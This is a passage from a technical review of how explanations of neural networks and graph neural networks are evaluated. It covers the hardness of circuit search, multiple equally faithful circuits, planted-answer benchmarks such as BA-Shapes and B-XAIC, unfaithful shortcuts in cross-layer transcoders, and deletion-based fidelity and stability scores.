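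Approximation doesn't help much. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. The problem remains hard even if the network's depth is limited. It is also hard to find a small set of input features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take, even in a network with a single hidden layer.

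Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so if we remove neurons one at a time, in any order, some removal must break the circuit. Binary search finds such a removal in about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The circuit just before that removal is faithful and needs the neuron about to be removed, but all its other neurons might be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this kind, which would explain why its results are often useful but contain unnecessary parts.

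These worst-case results don't show that any particular trained model is hard to analyse, since its structure might make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that it does, based on experiments so far. They see some hope for the single-input problem, because it can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist. A researcher who reports "the smallest circuit" in a large model still needs to give a reason to believe it is the smallest.

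### More than one perfect circuit

Even a search with unlimited computing time might find more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity.

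They also tried the reverse procedure, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each might run. They found 159 perfect placements across the two algorithms. In each one, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons in the network. So even a perfect result from interventions did not show which algorithm the network used.

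This is an exhaustive count in small networks, not a theorem about all networks. One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a perfect score guarantees a unique explanation, but it is little evidence of how common the problem is in language models. How much equally good circuits disagree in trained language models would have to be measured. Méloux and colleagues did not require the 85 circuits to be minimal, so some presumably differ only in superfluous connections, but that wouldn't explain why a single circuit can be interpreted in hundreds of ways. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

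Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss a completely different explanation. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that works is enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the model. But two incompatible explanations with perfect scores are a serious problem for someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answer, and being more readable does not make one of them more likely to be true.

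### Choosing between faithfulness and readability

Suppose a user has several candidate explanations and scores for both aims. A common way to choose is to add the scores with weights, as Verma and colleagues do when they reward familiar motifs. Take three invented explanations, with higher scores better on both counts:

| Explanation | Fidelity | Readability | Weighted sum with weight $w$ on fidelity |
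|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.10 | $0.10 + 0.80w$ |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.90 | $0.90 - 0.80w$ |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.45 | $0.45$ |

The third explanation is a sensible compromise, more readable than the first and more faithful than the second, but it never scores highest, whatever the weight. If $w$ is at least 0.5, the first explanation scores at least 0.50, and if $w$ is at most 0.5, the second does. A user who moves the weight from 0 to 1 sees only the two extremes and might conclude that no compromise exists. Whether explanations of real GNNs leave such gaps is an empirical question.

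The same limitation affects methods that add a size penalty to a loss, as GNNExplainer does. Some subgraphs of intermediate size may never be selected, whatever the weight of the penalty, even though they are the most faithful of their size. Setting a maximum size avoids this, because the method then looks for the most faithful explanation within that limit. The equivalent for readability is a minimum score. A user who requires at least 0.4 for both faithfulness and readability gets the third explanation. So does a user who ranks by the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is 0.45 for the third explanation and 0.18 for each of the others.

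## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they decide the answer in advance. Some attach a known shape to artificial graphs, some label real molecules by a rule, and some set a network's weights by hand. Only setting the weights fixes what the model computes. The other two methods fix what determines the label, but a trained GNN may arrive at the label in some other way.

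### Shapes planted in artificial graphs

BA-Shapes, a standard benchmark, starts with an artificial network of 300 nodes and attaches 80 "houses" to it at random places. A house has five nodes, arranged as a square with a triangular roof. A few random edges add noise. The GNN classifies each node as the top of a house, a shoulder, a bottom corner or not in a house, and the house around the node counts as the correct explanation. Tree-Cycles does the same with rings of six nodes attached to a tree. In BA-2Motif, the GNN classifies 1,000 whole graphs by whether each contains a house or a ring of five nodes.

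Explanations can score well on such graphs and still miss much of the correct subgraph. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, trained a three-layer GNN on BA-Shapes and ran GNNExplainer on it. The AUROC for shoulder nodes was 0.98, but when they cut the explanations to six edges, the number in a house, the explanations contained on average only 51% of the house's edges.

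Both figures can be right because almost all edges lie outside the house. Suppose (with invented numbers) there are six correct edges and 300 others, and an explainer ranks six wrong edges first and the six correct ones next. Each correct edge outranks 294 of the 300 others, so the AUROC is 0.98, although the top six edges are all wrong. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend the area under the precision–recall curve instead, which is not inflated by the many edges that are easy to leave out. GNNExplainer scored 0.51 on shoulder nodes by that measure.

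Cutting the explanation to the size of the planted shape also gives the explainer an unfair advantage, since nobody who explains a real molecule knows the right size beforehand. With a limit of 20 edges, GNNExplainer recovered 82% of the house around shoulder nodes but included many edges from outside the house. The cut can also change the prediction. On BA-Shapes, the GNN gave a different label for 19% of GNNExplainer's final subgraphs and 18% of PGExplainer's. For the top nodes of houses, GNNExplainer's rate was 66%.

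### When the GNN uses something else

A house is a ring of five nodes with one more edge across it. If the rest of the graph has no triangles, a GNN can solve BA-2Motif by predicting "house" when the triangle created by this edge is present and "ring" otherwise. A faithful explanation of "house" would then be the triangle, and the benchmark would count the other three edges of the house as missing. The mismatch is worse for "ring", which the GNN predicts because there is no triangle. No small subgraph explains that prediction, but the benchmark treats the ring as the correct explanation.

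Himmelhuber and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch in their GNN. They fed it parts of the graph and measured the entropy (uncertainty) of its prediction. For a top node, the entropy was almost as high with the whole house (1.21) as with the node alone (1.25). For shoulder nodes, the square or the triangle alone was enough for the GNN to predict the right label, with an entropy about as low as with the house. An explainer that returned the triangle would have scored lower than one that returned the planted answer, even though the triangle is more compact and arguably just as faithful.

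They propose choosing the correct explanation after training, by trying several candidate motifs around each kind of node and adopting the one for which the GNN predicts the right label with the lowest entropy. The correct explanation then depends on the GNN, which a test of faithfulness requires. But the search relies on the GNN's output for fragments, which may be out of distribution. It also favours small fragments that keep the label, and Azzolin and colleagues proved that such fragments can be identical for classifiers that follow different rules. Because the search is itself an explanation method, a benchmark based on it partly measures how well two methods agree.

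### Molecules labelled by a rule

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) keeps the planted answer fixed and tries to make sure that the GNN learns it. It labels 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, according to seven rules. Three rules check for boron, phosphorus and any halogen, respectively. Two check for larger patterns, namely indole (a pair of fused rings) and PAINS (a list of 480 substructures known to cause false alarms in drug screening). The other two check for more than four rings and for a ring of more than six atoms. Each label depends only on its rule, whereas in a dataset like MUTAG the label comes from a laboratory test and may depend on more than the nitro group.

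The benchmark has two scores. For molecules that contain the pattern, the subgraph score is the AUROC with which the explainer ranks the pattern's atoms or bonds above the rest. The null score covers molecules in which no atom matters more than any other, such as a molecule without boron in the boron task. An explainer should then treat all atoms alike. Proszewska and colleagues call an atom's score $x$ an outlier if

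$$x < Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1) \quad \text{or} \quad x > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores in that molecule. The null score is the share of these molecules without any outliers.

This rule detects small false alarms better than large ones. Suppose a molecule has 30 atoms and every score is 0 or 1. If two atoms score 1, both percentiles are 0 and those two atoms are outliers. If ten atoms score 1, then $Q_3 = 1$, the upper limit is 2.5, and the explainer passes even though it highlights a third of the molecule for no reason. Proszewska and colleagues therefore treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient.

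In *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025) used the benchmark to compare SEAL, their self-explaining GNN, with explainers applied to a GIN, a common architecture that sums the features of a node's neighbours. The table gives the paper's subgraph scores for GNNExplainer and for saliency, which rates an atom by how steeply the output changes with the atom's features. The atom shares come from Proszewska and colleagues.

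| Task | Atoms in the correct explanation | AUROC of the GIN's predictions | Saliency | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Phosphorus | 4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Halogens | 6% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Indole | 31% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| PAINS | 34% | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| More than four rings | 64% | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 27% | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

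GNNExplainer stays between 0.49 and 0.54, which is close to guessing, while the GIN scores between 0.93 and 1.00. For boron and phosphorus, GNNExplainer's failure can't be due to the GIN using something other than the right atoms, because saliency found those atoms perfectly in the same model. The ring tasks are harder to interpret because both explainers fail there. Either both are poor at finding rings, or the GIN relies on something other than the rings' atoms.

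Proszewska and colleagues report a better result for GNNExplainer on their own GIN, an average of 0.67 for atoms, compared with about 0.51 in the table. Differences between the trained models or in GNNExplainer's settings could explain the gap. The gap is large, so a single figure may not be a reliable measure of the method.

The null scores change the ranking. In Proszewska and colleagues' tests, guided backpropagation, another gradient method, was best at finding the right atoms, with an average of 0.87, but it also highlighted atoms in 59% of the molecules without the pattern. SubgraphX scored 0.74 on patterns and 0.94 on null cases. PGExplainer, which rates bonds, had the best subgraph score for bonds (0.72) but a null score of 0.02, so it nearly always highlighted some bonds in a molecule without the pattern. Tests on only molecules that contain the pattern would not reveal this failure.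 DnX and FastDnX, which distil the GNN into a simpler surrogate and explain the surrogate, had null scores of 0.22 and 0.12 for atoms, and the lowest overall averages of all the methods that rated the GIN's atoms.

### How closely the GIN follows the rule

High accuracy makes it more likely that the GIN learned the rule, but doesn't prove it. Proszewska and colleagues therefore replaced the atoms of the planted pattern with carbon and left the labels unchanged. If the GIN relies on those atoms, it should now get the positive cases wrong. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron and from 99.3 to 8.6 for indole. For PAINS it fell only from 94.0 to 39.6, so the GIN still flagged many molecules whose supposedly decisive atoms had been replaced. They also tested the GIN on another database of compounds, and on random combinations of atoms that don't resemble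 real molecules. Accuracy on the random combinations was at least 98% in the four tasks they tried, which did not include PAINS or the ring tasks.

A more direct test compares the rule with the GIN's behaviour. For small molecules, Proszewska and colleagues deleted every possible combination of atoms and computed exact Shapley values for the GIN, rather than relying on an explainer's approximations. They scored these values against the planted atoms. The average AUROC was 1.00 for the three element tasks and 0.98 for indole, but 0.77 for PAINS and 0.76 for large rings. In one PAINS molecule it was 0.10, which means the GIN's prediction depended mostly on atoms outside the pattern.

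On PAINS, an explainer that reproduced the Shapley values exactly would score about 0.77 on those molecules, while saliency scored 0.79 in the main test. The two sets of molecules differ, but the comparison suggests that an explainer can match the planted answer at least as well as the model does, and a higher score would not make it more faithful. Shapley values based on deletion are only one account of what the GIN uses, and they also have the problem of out-of-distribution inputs.

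Neither check covers the task of counting rings, and a GNN could do this simply without detecting any. In a connected molecule, the number of rings equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms, plus one. A GNN that sums over atoms could therefore give each atom a value of half its number of bonds, minus one, and then add one to the total. An atom with three bonds would contribute ½, an atom at the end of a chain would contribute −½, and an ordinary ring carbon with two bonds to its neighbours would contribute 0. This gives the right count for every connected molecule, including those from other databases, but a faithful explanation would point to branches and chain ends. There is no evidence that the GIN works this way, but if it did, the correct explanation would fail the benchmark.

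Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully guarantee the GIN relies only on the intended pattern. Their results are therefore most useful for the single elements and indole, where the checks agree.

### Known computations inside a network

Researchers can ensure that they know the correct circuit by setting a model's weights themselves. A compiler can turn a short program into a transformer in which every component has a known function. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two such transformers and found that it did better with zero ablation than with resampling. Compiled transformers are an easy case because they tend to store each quantity in its own place and to lack the backup and mixed-purpose components of trained models.

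An even smaller hand-built network reveals a flaw in cross-layer transcoders, the networks behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. The example comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), and a longer post of the same title gives the details. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes ($a$ XOR $b$) AND ($c$ XOR $d$). Its first layer computes

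$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and its second layer computes

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The sum reaches 2, and $i$ equals 1, only if both pairs differ. Computing the answer takes two steps, and the second needs the results of the first.

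The researchers trained two transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoder, in which each layer's features write only to that layer's output, recovered both steps. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also write to later layers, learned a lookup table that reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Four first-layer features each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote the final answer directly, and four others detected a pair that didn't differ. A graph of these features shows the inputs leading straight to the answer, which omits a step in the original network's computation. The original network does rely on that step, because cutting the connection between its layers destroys the answer.

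The training objective favors the shortcut because it rewards accurate outputs and few active features, and has no term for the steps in between. For a "true" input, describing what the network does takes three active features, one for each XOR and one for the AND, while the lookup table takes only one. If the penalty counts active features, writing to extra layers does not increase it. Anthropic's penalty also depends on the size of what a feature writes, but it concatenates the vectors for all layers before taking the length. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers therefore adds $\sqrt{N}$ to the penalty, whereas $N$ separate features, each writing to one layer, would add $N$. With four layers, the penalties are 2 and 4.

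Adding up the lengths separately for each layer would remove that discount. The researchers considered this the most promising remedy but had not yet tried it. A reader who had tried it on Qwen 3, a language model, commented that it barely changed how the active features were spread across layers.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a per-layer transcoder trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds of transcoder also gave different explanations of why Gemma-2-2b continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer version contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 controls, and changing them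 made the model write "selling" instead. The cross-layer version had no such features and made the answer look purely memorised. The researchers concede that the cross-layer version could still be right, because nobody knows the mechanism.

Per-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model's mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studies a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list, which it can compute as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. In the transcoder's training data, 95% of the lists are random and the other 5% are all the same list, three ones followed by zeros. The network treats this list like any other, but the transcoder learns a special feature for it, because using one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using the three that the ordinary method would need. The sparsity penalty therefore adds a mechanism that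 the model doesn't have, rather than removing a mechanism as it did in the Boolean example.

Olah proposes penalising differences between the derivatives of the two networks. In the original network, the first output depends only on the first number, but the special feature makes it depend on all three numbers that equal one. Adding the penalty removed the special feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to place little confidence in it.

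### Subcircuits that give the same answers

Knowing what function a trained network computes is less informative than knowing how a network's weights were designed. Méloux and colleagues knew that their networks computed XOR and could list every circuit, but many circuits fitted perfectly. Harder tests of the output might separate these circuits, since two that agree on the four XOR inputs could still differ on other inputs.

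The series of posts that includes *comparing across possible worlds* tried this on a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, again trained on XOR. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these were not contained in one another. Some had the same number of edges arranged differently, so choosing the smallest did not identify a single subcircuit. The series then tested slightly noisy inputs and much larger ones, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), but still could not confidently distinguish the two leading subcircuits.

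Training the network almost without noise produced clearer differences between the subcircuits, with one more robust to noise and another better on large inputs. For some noisy inputs, a subcircuit gave better answers than the full network, which makes it less faithful to the network. Intervening on values inside the network helped distinguish the candidates, but this is not guaranteed to work, since Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations that also passed their intervention tests.

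### What a planted answer leaves open

An explainer's failure to find a planted answer is more informative than its success. If it can't find the boron atom that a GIN demonstrably uses, there is little reason to trust its explanations of toxicity predictions. If it does find the atom, it may still fail on a model that spreads a computation over many parts or has backup components. Even the GIN that detects boron perfectly doesn't implement the simple rule behind the labels. Proszewska and colleagues found that its output depends on many combinations of atoms that play no part in the rule, although its Shapley values rank the boron atoms first.

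The hand-built networks, by contrast, have a mechanism that is known for certain but tiny. A lookup table for 16 possible inputs is small, but one might be impossible in a language model that has to handle any text. The Boolean example proves that an explanation can match a network's outputs perfectly and still omit a step, but it doesn't show how often this happens in attribution graphs of trained models.

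Planted answers also have names, such as a house, an indole or an AND of two XORs, because people chose them. Proszewska and colleagues expect faithfulness and plausibility to coincide on their tasks once an explainer recovers the rule. A benchmark of this kind contains no model whose faithful explanation is a set of scattered atoms that a chemist can't name, so it can't test whether a method would return those atoms or replace them with a familiar motif. A method restricted to a list of motifs may even have an advantage, because the right answer is on the list.

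## Deletion tests on trained graph networks

For most real datasets nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers delete parts of a graph and measure how the GNN's prediction changes. Unlike tests against planted answers, deletion tests can show whether an unreadable explanation scores better than a readable one. Verma and colleagues studied this by varying separate weights for faithfulness and readability.

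### An objective with three weights

For a target graph $G_T$ and a budget of $B$ edges, they look for

$$\text{Exp}(G_T,B)=\arg\max_{G'\subseteq G_T,\;|E(G')|\le B}\Bigl[w_f\,\text{fid}(G',G_T)+w_i\,\text{interp}(G')+w_s\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde G}\,\text{sim}\bigl(G',\text{Exp}(\tilde G,B)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here fid is the characterisation score, interp measures how well the explanation matches a library of motifs, and the last term measures stability, which is high when slightly altered graphs $\tilde G$ get similar explanations. The three weights add up to 1.

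The stability term refers back to Exp, so explaining one graph would require explaining altered copies of it, then altered copies of those, and so on. Verma and colleagues avoid this recursion by explaining the altered copies with only the fidelity and motif terms. Their program makes 25 altered copies of the target, keeps the ten most similar to it and explains each. It then searches the target again with all three terms, growing a connected subgraph one node at a time.

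The program computes stability by multiplying each similarity by the fidelity and motif reward of the altered copy's explanation. Stability therefore partly repeats the other two aims, as Verma and colleagues point out. The weight given to stability hardly mattered on MUTAG.

The motif score for an explanation $G'$ and a library of motifs $q$ is

$$S(G',q)=\frac{1}{1+\lVert\text{ReLU}(z_q-z_{G'})\rVert_2^2},\qquad \text{interp}(G')=\sum_q S(G',q)\,C(q),$$

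$$C(q)=\text{corr}[c][q]-\text{corr}[1-c][q].$$

The vectors $z$ come from a separate network, NeuroMatch, which is trained to make every coordinate of a motif's vector no larger than the same coordinate for any graph that contains the motif. $S$ is then 1 if the explanation contains the motif, and lower if any coordinate of the explanation's vector is smaller than the motif's. For example, if the motif's vector is (2, 1) and the explanation's is (1.5, 3), the shortfall is 0.5 in the first coordinate and $S = 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$.

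The weight $C(q)$ depends on the class $c$ that the GNN predicted. The term $\text{corr}[y][q]$ is the average number of times motif $q$ occurs in a graph of class $y$, divided by the number of motifs in the library. Verma and colleagues estimate it from labelled graphs set aside for this purpose, so they do not use the label of the graph being explained.

### Opposed on MUTAG, aligned on BA-2Motif

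The library for MUTAG has 22 entries, of which 20 are distinct, and consists of chemical groups and rings. Verma and colleagues fixed the budget at ten edges and the stability weight at one third, then varied fidelity's share of the remaining weight, $\rho = w_f/(w_f+w_i)$. Across the scan, fidelity and motif match were strongly anti-correlated:

| Fidelity share $\rho$ on MUTAG | Fidelity as $\rho$ increases | Motif match as $\rho$ increases |
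|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.27 | Rises | Stays constant |
| About 0.27 to 0.64 | Rises | Falls |
| Above about 0.64 | Has levelled off | Keeps falling |

Fidelity and motif match trade off only when the fidelity share is between 0.27 and 0.64. Raising the share makes explanations more faithful without reducing motif match below that range, and reduces motif match without improving fidelity above it. The paper's default weights, 0.833 for fidelity and 0.083 each for motifs and stability, give a share of 0.91, well above the range where there is a trade-off.

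The values 0.27 and 0.64 also depend on how fidelity is scaled. The program divides fidelity by 0.1 before applying the weights. Without that step, and ignoring stability, the values would be about 0.79 and 0.95. A user with another dataset or scaling would have to run a new scan.

On BA-2Motif, fidelity and motif match rose and fell together, and Verma and colleagues found no separate ranges. The library contains only the house and the ring, and a graph's label depends on which one it contains. The subgraph that best matches the library therefore also best preserves the prediction, so no choice of weights makes the two aims conflict.

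Repeat runs on 20 graphs show that the two scores are closely linked. When the budget rose from eight edges to ten, motif match jumped from about 0.2 to 1.9 and fidelity from 0.50 to 0.92. Verma and colleagues attribute the jump to the planted shapes not fitting into the smaller budgets, but a house has six edges and a five-node ring has five, so both should fit into eight. The program may count each edge twice, once in each direction, as graph software often does. A budget of ten would then cover only five bonds of a molecule.

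Verma and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the libraries. This is plausible, but the models differ too. The GNN for BA-2Motif classifies every graph correctly, while the one for MUTAG misclassifies 38 of 188 molecules. With that many errors, the MUTAG model may have learned patterns that don't correspond to chemical groups, in which case its faithful explanations would match even a well-chosen library poorly. Explaining one GNN with several libraries would separate the two causes. The scan may also have missed some good compromises on MUTAG, since a weighted sum can't reach all of them.

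### What the motif score measures

A formula, not human readers, scored the readability of these explanations, so the conflict on MUTAG is between deletion fidelity and that score. The formula gives most of its weight to very common patterns. Five of the 22 entries have weights between 0.52 and 0.92, and the rest are at most 0.23.

Two of the heavy entries are ethyl and ethene, which differ only in having a single or double bond between their two carbon atoms. NeuroMatch uses the type of each atom but not the type of bond, so it treats both entries as two connected carbons. Any explanation with a carbon–carbon bond therefore matches both. If the GNN predicts the class in which they are more common, together they add at least 1.04 to the explanation's score, compared with an average score of 1.35 on MUTAG. If it predicts the other class, they lower the score by the same amount. Neither the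 presence of two carbons nor a change in the prediction would affect how readable a chemist finds the explanation.

The library also counts a benzene ring twice, because its "cyclic butyl" entry is identical to benzene. Bond types can't fully explain the match, since benzene has six carbons and a cyclobutyl ring has four. One entry was probably drawn wrongly.

These weights may explain why SubgraphX, which uses no information about motifs, had a higher motif score on MUTAG than Verma and colleagues' method at every budget. In the SubgraphX paper's MUTAG examples, the method picked out carbon rings, which score very well under this library. Verma and colleagues also ran their method at the default weights, at which fidelity contributed at least 24 times as much to the reward as motif match did. Removing the motif term changed fidelity by less than 0.01, which is within the variation between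 runs. The comparison shows that an explainer can get a good motif score without being designed to find motifs, but it is weak evidence of how well Verma and colleagues' method finds them when a user asks for them.

On MUTAG, Verma and colleagues' method had higher fidelity than SubgraphX at every budget, though at six edges the lead was within the noise for one of their two similarity measures. On BAMultiShapes, another artificial dataset, SubgraphX had higher fidelity at every budget and their method had the better motif score, with all differences well above the noise. Verma and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the motifs a user wants to see and the subgraphs the GNN relies on.

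The clash may come mostly from the way Verma and colleagues count motifs. Their three motifs are a house, a wheel and a star (a central node with several neighbours). One well-connected node can be the centre of a huge number of stars. If it has 20 neighbours, there are 4,845 ways to choose four of them, and the program counts every order of the four separately. The star ends up with a weight of −3,238, compared with 0.3 for the house and 2.1 for the wheel. The motif score therefore depends almost entirely on whether an explanation contains a star, and a user interested in houses and wheels would learn almost nothing from it. Verma and colleagues describe the star's dominance as a limitation of their metric.

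On PROTEINS, both scores increased with the budget, and Verma and colleagues' method led on both, although its lead in fidelity was within the noise. The motif weights for this dataset are also uncertain. Verma and colleagues compared weights estimated from samples of 200 graphs with weights from the whole dataset. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern of weights, was 0.77 on PROTEINS and at least 0.999 on the other three datasets.

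### Predictions on damaged graphs

Fidelity can be misleading because it relies on predictions for graphs unlike those the GNN was trained on. A MUTAG molecule has about 18 atoms and 20 bonds. Keeping only a ten-bond explanation removes half of the bonds and leaves some atoms with fewer bonds than they could have in any real compound. The GNN wasn't trained to handle such a graph, so its prediction might reflect the damage rather than the importance of the missing atoms.

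Verma and colleagues' GNNs add up the vectors of all atoms before classifying, so deleting atoms can lower the score just by making the molecule smaller. Suppose every atom adds 0.2 to the score for "mutagenic", and a constant subtracts 2. A molecule of 18 atoms then scores 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83. Removing any nine atoms lowers the score to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45. Every nine-atom explanation therefore has a fidelity+ of 0.38, although no part of the molecule matters more than the rest. If all the training molecules had 18 atoms, a GNN with no constant and a contribution of 0.089 per atom would make the same predictions in training but give a probability of 0.69 after the deletion.

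*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, the paper in which fidelity+ peaked with half of the correct explanation missing, proposes smaller deletions. Write $S_\alpha$ for a random part of the explanation that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$, and $R_\beta$ for a random part of the other edges, chosen in the same way with probability $\beta$. The corrected scores for one graph are

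$$\text{fidelity}^{+}_{\alpha}=f(G)-\mathbb{E}\,f(G\setminus S_\alpha),\qquad \text{fidelity}^{-}_{\beta}=f(G)-\mathbb{E}\,f(S\cup R_\beta).$$

The ordinary scores are the special case $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the GNN processes graphs that are mostly intact. In dinitrobenzene, with the invented GNN that needs both nitrogen–oxygen bonds to recognise a nitro group, a group then survives with a probability of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the scores become:

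| Explanation | Fidelity+, ordinary | Fidelity+, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Fidelity−, ordinary | Fidelity−, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both nitro groups | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One nitro group | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The order stays the same, but the differences shrink, so random variation between samples matters more. The corrected fidelity− makes the incomplete explanation look nearly sufficient, because the second nitro group is usually still in the graph. The correction therefore makes the inputs more familiar to the GNN but the test less severe. Azzolin and colleagues proved that the corrected fidelity+ also doesn't penalise an explanation for including edges that the GNN ignores. In their experiments, changing how the test alters graphs reversed the ranking of two models with close scores.

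Another remedy is to retrain the GNN on the damaged graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. In *GNNX-BENCH*, a comparison of GNN explainers, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) train one new GNN on the explanations alone and another on the graphs with the explanations removed. They then divide each new GNN's accuracy by the original's. GNNs trained on the explanations didn't fully match the original's performance, while those trained on the remainders often did about as well as the original.

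The second result doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful to the original GNN, because retraining produces a different one. Suppose a GNN relies entirely on nitro groups, and molecules with nitro groups also tend to have several carbon rings. A GNN trained without the nitro groups can learn to use the rings and be almost as accurate, but the explanation "nitro groups" would still be perfectly faithful to the original GNN. Retraining therefore measures how much information about the label the data contain outside the explanation. Kosan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between explaining a model and explaining data.

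Some explainers produce counterfactuals, the smallest changes that flip a prediction. Verma and colleagues also checked whether molecules altered this way looked realistic. Real molecules rarely consist of separate pieces, but the counterfactual graphs differed from the originals in how often they were connected. Verma and colleagues suggest restricting the search to realistic graphs but have not yet tried it. This would make the predictions easier to trust, but it would also exclude some explanations, as a list of allowed motifs does.

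### Whether an explainer repeats its answer

Kosan and colleagues tested seven explainers that search for a subgraph sufficient for the prediction and four that search for counterfactuals, using 13 datasets. Their main score for the first group is the share of graphs for which the GNN predicts the same label from the explanation alone as from the full graph. No explainer was best on every dataset, and larger explanations did not always score higher. On MUTAG, adding more of PGExplainer's highest-ranked edges sometimes lowered the score, because the effect of an edge depends on which others are already present.

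They also measured whether explanations stay the same when they should. They compared pairs of explanations by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two ten-edge explanations that share five edges contain 15 different edges in total, so their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

The simplest test is to rerun the explainer on the same graph and GNN with a different random seed. The table compares GNNExplainer with RCExplainer, which looks for edges that are robust to small changes in the graph. Each returns ten edges. The chance column gives the estimated result for two random choices of ten edges from a graph of average size.

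| Dataset | Average edges per graph | Expected by chance | GNNExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.95–0.97 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.71–0.75 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.71–0.94 |
| PROTEINS | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.85–0.91 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.70–0.75 |

AIDS and NCI1 contain molecules, and IMDB-B contains networks of film actors. Two runs of GNNExplainer share between six and seven of their ten edges on Mutagenicity, but only about three on IMDB-B. The 0.80 for AIDS is less impressive than it looks because ten edges make up most of an average graph in that dataset.

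The GNN's computation is the same in both runs, so two very different explanations can't both be complete accounts of it. Yet the quality of GNNExplainer's explanations barely changed between runs. Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist and that a single one is incomplete. A deletion score doesn't distinguish between them, and a person who reads only one won't know that another run would have highlighted other atoms.

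An explainer that always returned the ten oldest edges in the file would get a perfect score of 1 because its answer never changed, even if that answer was wrong.

Kosan and colleagues also added random edges to the graphs. All the explainers became less stable, but those that train one network for a whole dataset, such as PGExplainer, were affected less than those that start over on each graph. In a third test, they kept the graphs the same and changed the GNN's architecture. Explanations for different architectures showed low agreement, which they count as a weakness of the explainers. But GNNs with different architectures may rely on different parts of a graph, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ.

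GNNExplainer's explanations vary almost as much between two runs on the same GNN as between GNNs with different architectures. On PROTEINS, agreement is 0.28 in both cases, and on the other datasets it is only slightly lower when the architecture changes. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from GNNExplainer itself, so using it to compare two models would mainly show noise. RCExplainer's agreement on PROTEINS, by contrast, drops from about 0.88 to 0.40 when the architecture changes, as one would expect if the models work differently.

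### Deletion compared with chance

An explanation's deletion score usually improves as it gets larger, so a fair comparison requires explanations of the same size. Chen and colleagues didn't ensure equal sizes when they tested SeeExplainer, the method that groups edges before scoring them. They measured fidelity+ minus fidelity−, in percentage points. SeeExplainer had the best score on all ten datasets with both kinds of GNN, often by a wide margin. On MUTAG, for example, it scored 64 and the next best method scored 41.

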